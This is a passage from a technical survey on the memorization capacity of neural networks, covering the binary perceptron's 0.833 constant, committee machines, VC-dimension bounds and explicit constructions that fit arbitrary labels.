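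They backed this up with a geometric estimate. At a load of 0.85, the region of real-valued solutions typically has a volume of 2^(−W), so it should contain about one of the cube's 2^W corners if its shape is unrelated to the cube. The estimate differs slightly from 0.83 because the region's shape isn't completely random. Simulations of small systems had given 0.75 ± 0.05, which is only marginally compatible with 0.83. Krauth and Mézard wrote that their solution might be exact but that more work was needed to check it.

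A perceptron with 1,000 binary weights has a predicted capacity of 833 random points. A perceptron with real-valued weights needs only 417 weights to fit that many, so restricting the weights to two values removes more than half of the effective parameters. Binary weights have a higher capacity per bit, however. A perceptron with 16-bit weights can fit at most two random points per weight, or an eighth of a point per bit, while the binary perceptron can fit 0.833 of a point per bit. The best known algorithms for finding the binary weights reach only about 0.75 to 0.77 points per weight, according to Stojnic (2025), in *Binary perceptron computational gap*.

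### Proving the constant 0.833

Turning the prediction into a theorem took 37 years. Shcherbina and Tirozzi's argument does not work here because it requires convexity. Kim and Roche, and also Talagrand, proved that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1, but their bounds were far from 0.833.

The lower bound came from Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*. The existence of solutions is usually shown with the second moment method. A large average number of solutions is weak evidence that a typical dataset has one, since rare datasets may account for nearly all of the average. But if the average of the squared number is not much larger than the square of the average, a fair share of datasets must have solutions. The plain version of this method fails for the binary perceptron, so Ding and Sun counted only solutions in a selected subset of weight vectors.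 They showed that at any load below 0.833, the probability that a solution exists stays above some positive number as the network grows. The proof depends on a certain function of one variable being negative except at two points, which they checked only with ordinary numerical integration.

A probability that stays above zero might still be small. Xu (2019) closed this gap for points with coordinates of +1 and −1 by proving, in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model*, that the probability of a fit drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a narrow range of loads, although his theorem does not locate the drop. So if the probability stays above zero at one load, it must be close to 1 at any slightly lower load. Nakajima and Sun later extended the result to a wide class of random points, including the normally distributed ones that Ding and Sun used, and showed that the threshold is the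 same for all of them.

Altschuler and Tikhomirov established an upper bound of 0.847 in 2024. Huang's *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* lowered it to 0.833 the same year, again subject to a numerical condition. The condition is that a certain function of two variables is never positive on the plane. Some accounts, including the lecture notes of Lucibello and Malatesta, date the proof to 2024, but both halves of it still depended on unverified numerical claims then.

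Shmalo verified both in July 2026, in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*. The programs use interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps a guaranteed range for every number instead of a rounded value. If the whole range is below zero, the number must be negative. Huang's condition was hard to verify this way for two reasons. The plane is unbounded, and the function approaches zero from below far from the center. The function also equals zero at one point, where no range, however narrow, can settle its sign.

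Shmalo removed the first difficulty with a change of coordinates that squeezes the plane into a bounded convex region, which the programs could cover with small cells. Near the troublesome point, the proof follows rays outward. The function and its slope are zero at the start of each ray, and the programs show that an upper bound on the function curves downward along the whole ray, so the function can't become positive. A similar analysis handles the function of Ding and Sun. Some constants in an early version of their paper failed the interval check, and Shmalo replaced that part of the argument.

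The number of random points a binary perceptron can fit, divided by its number of weights, converges to a constant between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work. Fable 5 devised the main mathematical steps, and Codex audited and repaired the programs. Independent cross-checks caught two mistakes, one of them a wrong sign in a formula. Interval arithmetic cannot detect such errors because it guarantees only the arithmetic, not the formulas. The final computations were run after both mistakes were corrected.

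### Choosing which inputs to use

The number of weights a perceptron uses is a poor guide to its capacity when those weights can be chosen to fit the data. Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025), in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, studied a perceptron that uses only a fraction ρ of its d inputs. For a fixed or randomly chosen set of inputs, Cover's rule applies and the capacity is 2ρd. Choosing the best set using the labels gives a higher capacity.

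With the best choice of 100 inputs out of 1,000, the capacity lies somewhere between 200, the capacity for a fixed choice, and roughly 900. The upper figure comes from counting. There are about 2^464 ways to choose the inputs, and by Cover's formula each choice can produce at most C(N, 100) labelings of N points. The product falls below half of 2^N at a little over 900 points. The classifier has only 100 nonzero weights whether the inputs are fixed or chosen, so the additional capacity comes from the information in the choice, just as the wiring of a network adds to its bit count.

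Xu and colleagues used the replica method to count the sets of inputs that allow a perfect fit. Almost every set does up to a load of 2ρ points per available input, where ρ is the fraction of inputs used. Above 2ρ, almost every set fails, but exponentially many still allow a perfect fit until a higher load, where none do. The calculation assumes replica symmetry, which they found to be unstable above 2ρ, so their capacity curve is an approximation. They also ran a greedy search that adds one input at a time, with 64, 128 and 256 inputs. It found perfect fits beyond 2ρ, though fewer than the theory allows.

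The size of the pool matters when a study tests thousands of measurements and reports that a handful of them perfectly separate two groups of patients. Under Cover's rule, perfectly separating 300 patients with 100 measurements would be strong evidence of a real pattern. But if those 100 were chosen from a pool of 1,000, a perfect separation might be possible even with random labels.

### Changing the output

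A perceptron's label changes only once as its weighted sum rises, but Benatti and colleagues analyzed a unit whose oscillating output makes the label switch back and forth. Their replica calculation gives the usual capacity of 2 at zero frequency, and the capacity grows without limit as the frequency increases. They were studying a quantum version of the perceptron, but they call the increase in capacity a "pseudo quantum advantage" because an ordinary unit with the same activation function would have it too. As with the sine unit with one weight, the capacity increases without any added weights.

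Labels can also be more complex than a yes or a no. In a language model, the inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector, and the output is a vector too. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest model of this kind. The model takes a sequence of s tokens, each a vector of e numbers, multiplies each vector by its own e × e matrix of weights and adds up the results, so it has W = s·e² weights in total. Each training example pairs a random sequence with a random target direction.

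If the output only has to be less than 90 degrees from the target, the capacity is 2W examples, or two per weight, as for an ordinary perceptron. If the angle must be at most 45 degrees, the capacity drops to 2W/e. As the permitted angle shrinks to zero, the capacity approaches W/(e − ½). These results come from replica calculations and agree with simulations using 1,000 tokens and small values of e.

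Each example uses up e − ½ weights. For the output to point exactly along the target, its components in the e − 1 directions perpendicular to the target must be zero, which gives e − 1 equations. The output must also point in the target's direction rather than the opposite one, which gives one inequality. Each equation uses up one weight, as in a linear model with real-valued targets, and the inequality uses up half a weight, as in Cover's rule.

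With 250 tokens of four numbers each, the model has 4,000 weights. It can store 8,000 examples if the outputs only need to have the correct sign, and about 1,143 if they must match exactly. Estimating the effective parameter count as half the number of stored examples would give 4,000 in the first case and 571 in the second, though the model uses all its weights in both.

### Committee machines

The simplest network with a hidden layer is the committee machine, which labels each pattern by the majority output of its h hidden threshold units. Each unit receives a separate share of the inputs in the tree version and all of the inputs in the fully connected version. All W adjustable weights belong to the hidden units, with W/h per unit.

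Mitchison and Durbin found an upper limit for such networks in 1989 with a short argument from Cover's formula. A unit with W/h weights can produce C(N, W/h) labelings of N points, so the whole network can produce at most C(N, W/h)^h. Capacity ends when this number falls below half of 2^N. For large networks, the limit is the load α at which

h · H₂(1/(αh)) = 1,

where H₂(p) = −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p). With one unit, the solution is 2. With three units it is about 5.4 points per weight and with 100 units about 11.6, and for large h it grows like log₂h.

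The true capacity is lower, because different settings of the hidden units often lead to the same labels. With three units, a point gets the label 1 if at least two of them output 1. Each assignment of hidden outputs that gives all N points the right labels has its own convex region of weights, but the union of these regions, which is the set of solutions, is not convex. Replica symmetry therefore fails here as well. Barkai, Hansel and Sompolinsky showed in 1992 that assuming it for tree committees gives a capacity per weight that grows like √h, which violates Mitchison and Durbin's limit. For three units, replica symmetry gives a capacity of about 4 points per weight, and allowing for broken symmetry lowers it to about 3.

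In 1995 Monasson and Zecchina calculated the volumes of the separate regions and concluded that the capacity of a tree committee with a large number h of hidden units grows like (16/π)·√(ln h) points per weight. This is slower than the limit of log₂h. A machine that outputs the product of its hidden units' ±1 votes does approach that limit. Rigorous results are weaker. In 2023 Stojnic proved that the replica-symmetric values are upper bounds for tree committees, which gave the first improvement on Mitchison and Durbin's limit for up to five hidden units. Later that year he improved the limit for any number of units.

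A committee of three units with 1,000 weights in total would fit about 3,000 random points, as many as a single perceptron with 1,500 weights, so its effective parameter count is higher than its actual one. Xiong, Kwon and Oh found in 1997 that the capacity per weight of fully connected committees also grows like √(ln h). This seems to conflict with Kowalczyk's ceiling of about two points per weight for fully connected networks, but that ceiling allows for rare, difficult arrangements of the points, while the replica method describes typical ones.

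How the capacity per weight grows with h also depends on the type of hidden unit. Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina calculated in 2019 that the capacity of a tree committee of ReLU units stays below three points per weight for any number of hidden units.

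## Shattering, the VC dimension and the number of parameters

Cover and Gardner measured capacity on random points, where a classifier only has to fit most labelings. In 1968 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced a stricter measure that makes no assumption about where the points come from. They defined the growth function of a class of functions as the largest number of labelings the class can produce on N points, over all possible positions of the points. The VC dimension, named after them, is the largest N at which the growth function equals 2^N.

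For lines in the plane, points in general position allow the most labelings, so Cover's formula gives the growth function. It equals 2, 4, 8, 14 and 22 for N = 1 to 5 points, and only the first three values equal 2^N.

Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1, which equals their number of weights including the bias. Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove the lower bound using the origin and the point one unit along each of the d axes. For any assignment of targets +1 or −1 to these points, the proof sets the bias to the origin's target and each weight to the target of the point on its axis minus the bias. The weighted sum plus the bias then equals the target at all d + 1 points. No set of d + 2 points can be shattered, because any such set can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions containing them) overlap, and no hyperplane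 separates such groups.

Once the growth function of a class with VC dimension V falls below 2^N, it grows no faster than roughly N^V. The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds it by (N choose 0) + … + (N choose V), which is exactly half of 2^N at N = 2V + 1. Cover's capacity, the number of points at which a classifier can still produce half of the labelings, therefore cannot exceed 2V + 1 for any class. A single threshold unit almost reaches this limit, with a capacity of 2V.

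### Why the points may be chosen favorably

The VC dimension is an upper limit on memorization capacity in the stricter sense, because a class needs to shatter only one set of points of a given size, not every set. The two numbers can be far apart. Kowalczyk's result implies that a threshold network with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units can shatter 5,001 points along a suitable curve, so its VC dimension is at least 5,001. But the same network cannot memorize every set of 52 distinct points. If the points lie on a straight line, each hidden unit changes its output at most once along the line, so the network's label changes at most 50 times, and alternating labels on 52 points would require 51 changes.

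### Counting sign patterns

Cover's way of counting labelings does not carry over to networks with hidden layers, but a cruder count does. If we fix the N input points and treat the W weights as variables, the network's output at each point is a function of the weights, and the point gets the label 1 where that function is positive. Each labeling is therefore a pattern of signs of N functions, and we need to count the possible patterns.

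With one weight and polynomial outputs, this is easy to see. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, so N of them have at most ND roots between them, and the sign pattern can change only at a root. The number of patterns therefore grows in proportion to N, while the number of labelings doubles with every new point. Hugh Warren proved a version for many variables in 1968, and Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum applied this kind of count to neural networks in the 1990s. In a slightly improved form, it states that N polynomials of degree at most D in W variables, with N ≥ W, have at most

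2 · (2eND/W)^W

sign patterns, where e is 2.718….

To shatter N points, a model must be able to produce all 2^N labelings of them. The upper bound on the number of labelings drops below 2^N at about 4.7 points per weight for polynomials of degree 1, 6.0 for degree 2 and 8.9 for degree 10, so the degree has little effect. The bound is also loose, since a single threshold unit has degree 1 and its VC dimension equals its number of weights.

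The output of a ReLU network is a piecewise polynomial function of its weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives a toy example of a network with two hidden units, whose output is w₃·ReLU(w₁x) + w₄·ReLU(w₂x). For a positive input x, the signs of w₁ and w₂ divide the space of weights into four regions. The output in these regions is 0, w₃w₁x, w₄w₂x, or w₃w₁x + w₄w₂x, all polynomials in the weights of degree at most 2.

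Larger networks need the same division once per layer. The total entering a first-layer unit is linear in the weights, because the input point is fixed. With k₁ units and N points there are k₁N such totals, and Warren's bound limits the number of sign patterns they can have. Each pattern marks out a region of weight space where every first-layer unit is either on or off for every point. Inside that region, the totals entering the second layer are polynomials of degree 2 in the weights of the first two layers. Their signs divide the region further. The totals entering the third layer then have degree 3, and the process continues up to the output. Multiplying the bounds for all L layers gives

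number of labelings ≤ product over i = 1, …, L of 2 · (2e·N·i·kᵢ/Wᵢ)^(Wᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of units in layer i and Wᵢ is the number of weights in layers 1 to i together. The VC dimension is at most the N at which this product falls below 2^N.

The product is simpler for threshold networks. A threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1, so each layer's outputs are constant inside each region, and the next layer's totals depend only on its own weights. The factor i therefore disappears, and Wᵢ counts only the weights of layer i.

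### Bounds for threshold and ReLU networks

Cover (1968) and Baum and Haussler (1989) proved that a threshold network with W weights has a VC dimension of at most order W log W. It remained unclear whether the logarithmic factor was necessary. Bartlett (1993), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*, proved that two-layer threshold networks have a VC dimension at least proportional to W. Maass (1994), in *Neural nets with superlinear VC-dimension*, then showed that for every depth from three layers up, some threshold networks reach order W log W, even when all inputs are 0 or 1. These networks can therefore shatter about log W points per weight.

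ReLU networks can have a larger VC dimension. Goldberg and Jerrum gave an upper bound of order W² for them. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the VC dimension is at most of order WL·log W, and that for any W and L, within wide limits, some ReLU network reaches order WL·log(W/L). The two bounds agree up to a constant factor unless the network has almost as many layers as weights.

These statements describe growth rates, so the table applies the counting argument to three specific networks, each with 100 inputs, one output and about 30,000 weights. It gives the largest number of points that the argument allows each network to shatter.

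| Hidden layers | Weights | Limit with threshold units | Limit with ReLU units | ReLU limit per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 298 | 30,397 | 441,000 | 700,000 | 23 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 30,401 | 442,000 | 1,272,000 | 42 |
| 10 layers of 52 | 30,109 | 463,000 | 3,611,000 | 120 |

Going from one hidden layer to ten raises the limit fivefold for ReLU units and by 5% for threshold units. Once we know which threshold units are on for each point, the values of their incoming weights no longer matter. A ReLU unit also passes on how far its total exceeds zero, so changing an early weight shifts the totals in every later layer and can switch units there on or off. In the product, a first-layer weight of a ReLU network is counted L times in the exponent and a last-layer weight once.

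Bartlett and colleagues call the average number of appearances the effective depth. It is about 2.0, 3.0 and 6.9 for the three networks in the table, and would be close to 1 for a network of any depth with nearly all its weights next to the output. Weights near the input therefore contribute most to the limit, a fact not apparent from earlier bounds.

The table shows upper bounds, and no one knows how close these particular networks come to them. Bartlett and colleagues' construction uses a different design, which stores many labels in the digits of a single weight. It can shatter 359,842 points with 30,401 weights and 13 layers. A linear classifier would need 359,842 weights for that, so by this measure the network's effective parameter count is almost 12 times its actual one. However, the network has more than 25,000 inputs, and most of its weights are in the first layer.

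All of these bounds assume weights of unlimited precision. If a computer stores each weight in 16 bits, the network with three hidden layers of 100 units has 486,416 bits, so by the bit-counting limit it cannot shatter more than that many points. The sign-pattern bound allows 1,272,000. For ReLU networks with ordinary number formats, bit counting can therefore give the tighter limit.

### One parameter, infinite VC dimension

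In many simple classes, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. For example, rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have four parameters and a VC dimension of four. Lecture notes from UC Irvine give rectangles at any angle as an exception, because allowing rotation adds a fifth parameter but raises the VC dimension to seven.

The sine unit, whose only parameter is γ, breaks the link completely. It labels x with 1 if sin(γx) is positive and with 0 otherwise. It can shatter the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, 1/2^N for any N. To produce the labels y₁, …, y_N, set

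γ = π · (1 + the sum of 2^i over all points i with label 0).

Suppose the labels of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 are 1, 0 and 1. Only the second point has label 0, so γ = π(1 + 4) = 5π. The sines of 5π/2, 5π/4 and 5π/8 are positive, negative and positive, matching the labels.

The formula works for any labels because the sign of the sine at the point 1/2^j depends only on that point's label. Terms from later points add whole multiples of 2π to γx, which do not affect the sine. The 1 and the terms from earlier points together add between 0 and π, so the sine is positive unless the point's own term changes it. That term adds π if the label is 0, which makes the sine negative.

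The VC dimension is therefore infinite even with only one parameter. The sign-pattern argument fails here because sin(γx), as a function of γ, has infinitely many roots, while a polynomial has only finitely many. Apart from a constant final digit, γ/π in binary is the list of labels with 0 and 1 swapped. Fitting 1,000 points therefore requires γ/π to be about 1,000 bits long, consistent with the bit-counting limit.

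Although the sine unit can shatter a million suitably chosen points, it cannot fit arbitrary labels on arbitrary points either. For example, it cannot fit the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 with labels 1, 1, 0 and 1. The first two labels require γ to lie between 0 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π, and the third requires γ to be at least π/3. But between π/3 and π/2, the sine of 4γ is negative, so the unit gets the fourth label wrong.

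### Shattering every set in general position

The sine unit can shatter large sets of points only when the points are suitably chosen. By Sontag's theorem, certain classes of smooth models with W parameters cannot shatter every set of 2W + 2 points in general position. A model of this type that shatters every set of k points in general position must therefore have at least (k − 1)/2 parameters.

An informal count of equations explains the number 2W + 2. If the points form W + 1 tight pairs and the two points of each pair have opposite labels, a continuous model that fits them must output zero somewhere between the points of every pair. These conditions give W + 1 equations in W unknowns, which generally have no solution. For example, a line can pass through any two places in the plane but usually not through three, so it usually can't split three tight pairs of points. A line has three weights,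 so 2W + 2 gives eight points, but six are enough here because rescaling all the weights leaves the line unchanged, which makes one weight redundant.

This argument does not apply to the sine unit. To split two pairs of points located at z₁ and z₂, the unit needs a zero at both places, which is possible only if z₁/z₂ is a ratio of whole numbers. Few values of z₁ and z₂ meet this condition exactly, but all are arbitrarily close to values that do. So however close together the points in each pair are, some γ places a zero between them in both pairs. Sontag's theorem holds only for classes that exclude such unlimited oscillation.

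A model with 1,000 parameters that the theorem covers cannot shatter every set of 2,002 points in general position. A linear threshold unit with 1,000 weights shatters every such set of 1,000. Measured this way, a smooth network's effective parameter count is at most about twice its actual one, at any depth. The VC dimension can grow much faster than the number of weights, W. Koiran and Sontag constructed networks whose VC dimension is at least of order W², the highest growth rate that Goldberg and Jerrum's bound allows for networks with piecewise-polynomial units. A network with 1,000 weights might therefore shatter some set of hundreds of thousands of points without shattering every set of 2,002 in general position.

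### Measuring the VC dimension by experiment

Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed their theory to predict when a classifier's training error is a good guide to its error on new data, although the guarantees are too loose to explain why large networks succeed. Applying the theory requires knowing the VC dimension, which is hard to calculate for most models. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*, proposed estimating it by experiment.

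McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011) describe the procedure in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*. It generates 2n labeled points, splits them into two halves, flips all the labels in the second half, and trains the classifier on both halves together. It then computes the classifier's error rate on each half using the original labels, and takes the difference. The flipped labels push the classifier to be right on the first half and wrong on the second, so training makes this difference as large as it can.

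If the classifier can memorize all 2n points, its error rates are 0 and 1 and the difference is 1. With more points than it can memorize, the difference shrinks. Vapnik and colleagues derived a curve for the expected difference that depends only on τ = n/h, where h is the VC dimension. It equals 1 for τ below one half, and from there on

0.16 · (ln(2τ) + 1)/(τ − 0.149) · (√(1 + 1.2(τ − 0.149)/(ln(2τ) + 1)) + 1).

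For a classifier with h = 100, the curve stays at 1 up to n = 50, then falls to 0.72 at n = 100, 0.49 at n = 200 and 0.19 at n = 1,000. An experimenter repeats the procedure many times at several values of n, averages the differences, and picks the h whose curve best fits the averages.

Vapnik and colleagues tested the method on linear classifiers, whose known VC dimension is the number of inputs plus one. The method gave this value regardless of how they generated the data.

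Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues applied the method to classifiers of handwritten digits in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, before the method itself was published. They trained on 600 images of 16 × 16 pixels, for which a linear classifier has 257 weights, including the bias. They added weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, and calculated an effective capacity by counting each direction in weight space as λ/(λ + γ) of a parameter, where λ is the curvature of the training error in that direction and γ is the strength of the penalty. If the error is nearly flat in some direction, the penalty largely determines the weights there and the direction counts as almost zero parameters.

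At the best penalty, the capacity was a third of the nominal 257, and the error rate on new images fell from 12.7% to 6.3%. Measurements of the VC dimension agreed well with the formula. Guyon and colleagues then added products of pairs of pixels as inputs, which gave the classifier 66,049 weights. That figure counts most products twice, so at most 33,153 weights are independent. With weight decay and some blurring of the images, the formula gave a capacity of 196, and the error rate on new images fell to 0.8%.

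This method measures what Guyon and colleagues called an effective VC dimension, which reflects the data, the architecture and the learning algorithm together. Weight decay reduces this number but leaves the strict VC dimension at 257. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by the same positive number does not change any label, so a classifier with small weights can produce every labeling that one with large weights can.

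The method is less well supported for networks with hidden layers. Vapnik and colleagues' published tests covered only linear classifiers, and they set the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically. The theory assumes that training finds the classifier with the fewest errors. Network training often falls short of this, which makes the measured difference, and therefore the estimated dimension, too small. The original paper gave no margin of error. McDonald and colleagues supplied one, but their theorem requires at least 6,700 training runs to guarantee that the estimate is probably within one of the true value, and far more for most classifiers.

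## Networks constructed to fit any labels

An explicit construction turns any labeled dataset into weights that fit it, which gives a lower bound on the number of points a network can fit, while the VC dimension gives an upper bound. Early constructions used about one hidden unit per point. In 1988, Eric Baum reduced the requirement to about one weight per point. Since 2020, researchers have built networks with far fewer weights than points by storing many labels in the digits of a single weight.

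### From one unit per point to one weight per point

With almost any activation function, a network with one hidden layer can fit N distinct points using N hidden units. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) proves this with linear algebra. Each hidden unit produces a list of N outputs, one per data point, and the network's outputs are a weighted sum of these lists. If the activation function is not a polynomial, the lists of all possible units span the N-dimensional space of targets. Some N of these lists therefore form a basis, so those N units can fit any targets with the right output weights. Each unit has d incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, so the network has N(d + 2) weights.

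Only the N outgoing weights depend on the labels, so this construction wastes many parameters. In 2017 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave all the hidden ReLU units the same incoming weights. The network then has only d shared incoming weights, N biases and N outgoing weights, or 2N + d parameters in total. The shared weights project the points onto a line, and almost any choice of them gives every point a different position. Each unit's bias makes it switch on just before one of these positions.

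Suppose the positions are 1, 2 and 3 and the targets are 5, 0 and 2. With units that switch on at 0, 1 and 2, the network computes

w₁·ReLU(z) + w₂·ReLU(z − 1) + w₃·ReLU(z − 2).

Only the first unit is on at z = 1, so w₁ must be 5. At z = 2 the first unit contributes 10, and w₂ = −10 brings the total to 0. At z = 3 the first two units contribute 15 − 20 = −5, and w₃ = 7 brings the total to 2. Each new point adds a unit that has no effect on the earlier points, so a solution always exists. The figure 2N + d, which Bubeck and colleagues list as a number of units, is the number of weights when shared weights are counted once. An ordinary fully connected layer would keep a separate copy of the shared weights for each unit, giving N(d + 2) weights.

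Baum's construction also uses the incoming weights. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can pass through any d points, and if the points are in general position, it misses all the others. Two threshold units with the same incoming weights and slightly different biases define a thin slab around this hyperplane, and the difference between their outputs is 1 inside the slab and 0 outside. The construction divides the points labeled 1 into groups of d, assigns each group a slab and adds up the output differences. If more than half of the points are labeled 1, it assigns slabs to the points labeled 0 instead and subtracts the sum from 1. At most N/2 points need slabs, and each slab takes two units, so about N/d units are enough.

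Bubeck and colleagues extended this idea to ReLU units and real-valued targets. Their construction starts with two ReLU units with incoming weights u and u + ηv. If η is small enough, the difference between their outputs, divided by η, is v·x at every data point where the units are on and 0 where they are off. A second pair with a slightly higher threshold cancels this output beyond a thin slab around the hyperplane, so the four units together output v·x at the d points on the hyperplane and 0 at all other data points. Fitting the d targets means solving d linear equations for the d numbers in v. Fitting all N points takes 4⌈N/d⌉ units.

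For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, the four recipes compare as follows.

| Construction | Labels | Hidden units | Weights | Points per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per point | real numbers | 10,000 | 1,020,000 | 0.01 |
| Zhang and colleagues, shared weights | real numbers | 10,000 | 20,100 | 0.50 |
| Baum, threshold units | two classes | 100 | 10,200 | 0.98 |
| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU units | real numbers | 400 | 40,800 | 0.25 |

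Baum's construction is close to the best possible for a network of its kind. By Kowalczyk's result, a network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 threshold units has a capacity of at most 20,002 points, about twice as many as Baum's network of the same size fits.

Fitting the labels with few units requires very large weights. Bubeck and colleagues measure weight size by multiplying the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector by the size of its outgoing weight and summing over the units. For some datasets, a ReLU network needs a total of at least √N/8 even to fit the labels approximately. On random points, the slab network's total is at least of order N²/√d, because each slab must be thin enough to exclude all the other points. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, √N/8 is 12.5 and N²/√d is 10 million. Bubeck and colleagues also constructed a network whose total is nearly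 as small as possible, but it fits the labels only approximately. These differences matter because Bartlett showed in 1998 that the total predicts a network's performance on new data better than the number of units does.

### What a second hidden layer adds

Adding a second hidden layer greatly reduces the number of units needed to fit N points, but the number of weights stays proportional to N. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie showed that ReLU networks can use the connections between the two layers for storage, and so fit N points with on the order of √N units. Two layers of 1,000 units have a million connections between them. For a million points in 100 dimensions, √N is 1,000, whereas Baum's single layer would need 10,000 units.

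Threshold networks are harder to handle because each unit outputs only whether its input exceeds a threshold, not by how much. Baum asked in 1988 whether deep threshold networks could also fit N points with about √N units. Vershynin gave an almost complete positive answer in 2020 for points on a sphere that are not too close together.

Vershynin's first two layers have random weights and high thresholds, so each unit responds to only a small fraction of the inputs. Random patterns with few active units rarely overlap, so the two layers turn the data points into nearly perpendicular vectors. Vershynin then adds up the vectors of all points labeled 1, each with a random sign, and uses the sum as a weight vector. Because the vectors are nearly perpendicular, a point's inner product with this weight vector is near +1 or −1 if its label is 1 and near 0 if its label is 0. Two threshold units can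 detect whether the inner product is far from 0 in either direction. This works for roughly as many points as the weight vector has entries. For larger datasets, Vershynin splits the points into batches and uses separate units for each.

The capacity of such a network is at least proportional to the number of connections after the second hidden layer, divided by (log N)⁵. For a million points, (log N)⁵ is about 500,000. The theorem therefore shows how capacity grows with size in enormous networks, but it gives no useful estimate for networks of practical size. Rajput and colleagues later weakened the separation requirement considerably.

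### Fewer weights than points

A ReLU network needs at least as many weights as points to fit arbitrary real-valued targets. With the N points held fixed, the network's outputs are piecewise polynomial functions of its W weights, so varying the weights produces a set of outputs with at most W dimensions. This set can fill the N-dimensional space of targets only if W ≥ N. Yang and Yang recount this argument from earlier work. It does not apply when the labels come from a finite list of classes, because the network then only has to reach certain isolated combinations of outputs.

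This gap led to the first construction with fewer weights than points. In *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that on the order of N^(2/3) weights are enough to fit any labels on N points if the ratio between the largest and smallest distances in the dataset is not astronomically large. The number of weights depends on this ratio only through its logarithm, which is below 17 in base 2 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

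Park and colleagues calculated that 0.7 million weights are enough to classify one million ImageNet images perfectly. They also calculated that 4.5 million weights are enough for 15.8 million labeled boxes in the Open Images collection, or one weight for every 3.5 boxes. These figures hold for any assignment of labels.

The savings depend on depth, since Bartlett and colleagues' bound implies that ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers need at least on the order of N/log N weights to fit any labels for N examples. Width matters much less, and networks only three units wide can do it with on the order of N^(2/3) weights. In Park and colleagues' experiments, deep networks often fitted their training data better than shallow ones with a similar number of weights. But when both fitted the training data equally well, the shallow, wide networks often did better on new data.

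### Packing labels into the digits of a weight

A year later, Vardi and colleagues lowered the count to about √N with a network only 12 units wide. The network is essentially a dictionary. Each data point gets an address, a position on a line, and a few very long weights store the addresses and labels as digits. Given an input, the network computes its address, selects the right weights and reads through their digits until it finds a matching address.

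The first step is to project the points onto a line. A poorly chosen direction could put two distant points almost on top of each other, but there is always a direction along which no distance shrinks by more than a factor of about N²√d. Multiplying the positions by a large number then puts every pair at least 2 apart, so that no two positions have the same whole-number part. This part is the point's address. For points within distance r of the origin, addresses run from 0 to at most

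R = 10·r·N²·√(πd)/δ,

where δ is the smallest distance between two points. For a million points in 100 dimensions, with r = 1 and δ = 0.01, R is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, and writing down an address takes 54 binary digits.

Next, the recipe sorts the points by address and splits them into about √N groups of about √N neighbors. It joins the addresses in each group into one long whole number and the labels into another. Suppose a group has the addresses 5, 9 and 14 and the labels 1, 0 and 1. In four binary digits the addresses are 0101, 1001 and 1110, so the address number is 010110011110 in binary, or 1,438. The label number is 101 in binary, or 5. Given a point's address, the network must produce its group's two numbers. These are the same for every point in the group, so a few weights per group are enough.

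The last step is to read the digits. Let z be a number from 0 up to but not including 1 with n binary digits after the point. A layer can compute

2ⁿ · [ReLU(z − ½ + 2⁻ⁿ) − ReLU(z − ½)],

which is 1 if the first digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Doubling z and subtracting this digit moves the next digit to the front, ready for the next layer. Vardi and colleagues read the digits with a triangle-shaped function, applied over and over, which serves the same purpose.

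In the example, an input at position 9.3 belongs to this group. The network reads the first four digits, 0101, which encode 5. This does not match the position, so the network discards the first label. The next four digits, 1001, encode 9, which matches, so the network keeps the second label, 0. It then reads 14, finds no match and discards the third label. Only one address can match because the addresses are at least 2 apart.

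The network uses a few weights for each of about √N groups, and a few weights per digit to read about √N addresses. Choosing the group size to balance these two weight counts gives a total of order √(N log N) weights, provided that δ shrinks no faster than some power of 1/N and that the number of inputs d is at most about √N. The first layer needs d weights regardless, because each input the network uses requires at least one weight.

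The constants are large, however. Yang and Yang give exact sizes for their version of the network. With one natural choice of settings, fitting two-way labels on the million points described above takes a network 22 units wide and 22,744 layers deep, with 11.5 million weights. That is more than ten times as many weights as Baum's network would need. For a billion points, the same construction uses about 421 million weights, or 2.4 points per weight. Packing the digits in this way uses fewer weights than there are points only for datasets of well over 100 million points.

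The weights also need impractically high precision. In the network for a million points, each long address number has 7,182 binary digits, while the standard 64-bit floating-point format stores numbers to 53 binary digits of precision.

### Why the square root is the limit

Known upper bounds on the VC dimension show that Vardi and colleagues' construction cannot be improved by much. A network that memorizes every separated set of N points has a VC dimension of at least N. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights is at most c·W² for some constant c, so W must be at least √(N/c). If the number of classes grows like a power of N, the minimum rises to order √(N log N), which the construction matches up to a constant factor.

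Memorizing every separated set thus takes a ReLU network at most a logarithmic factor more weights than shattering a single favorable set.

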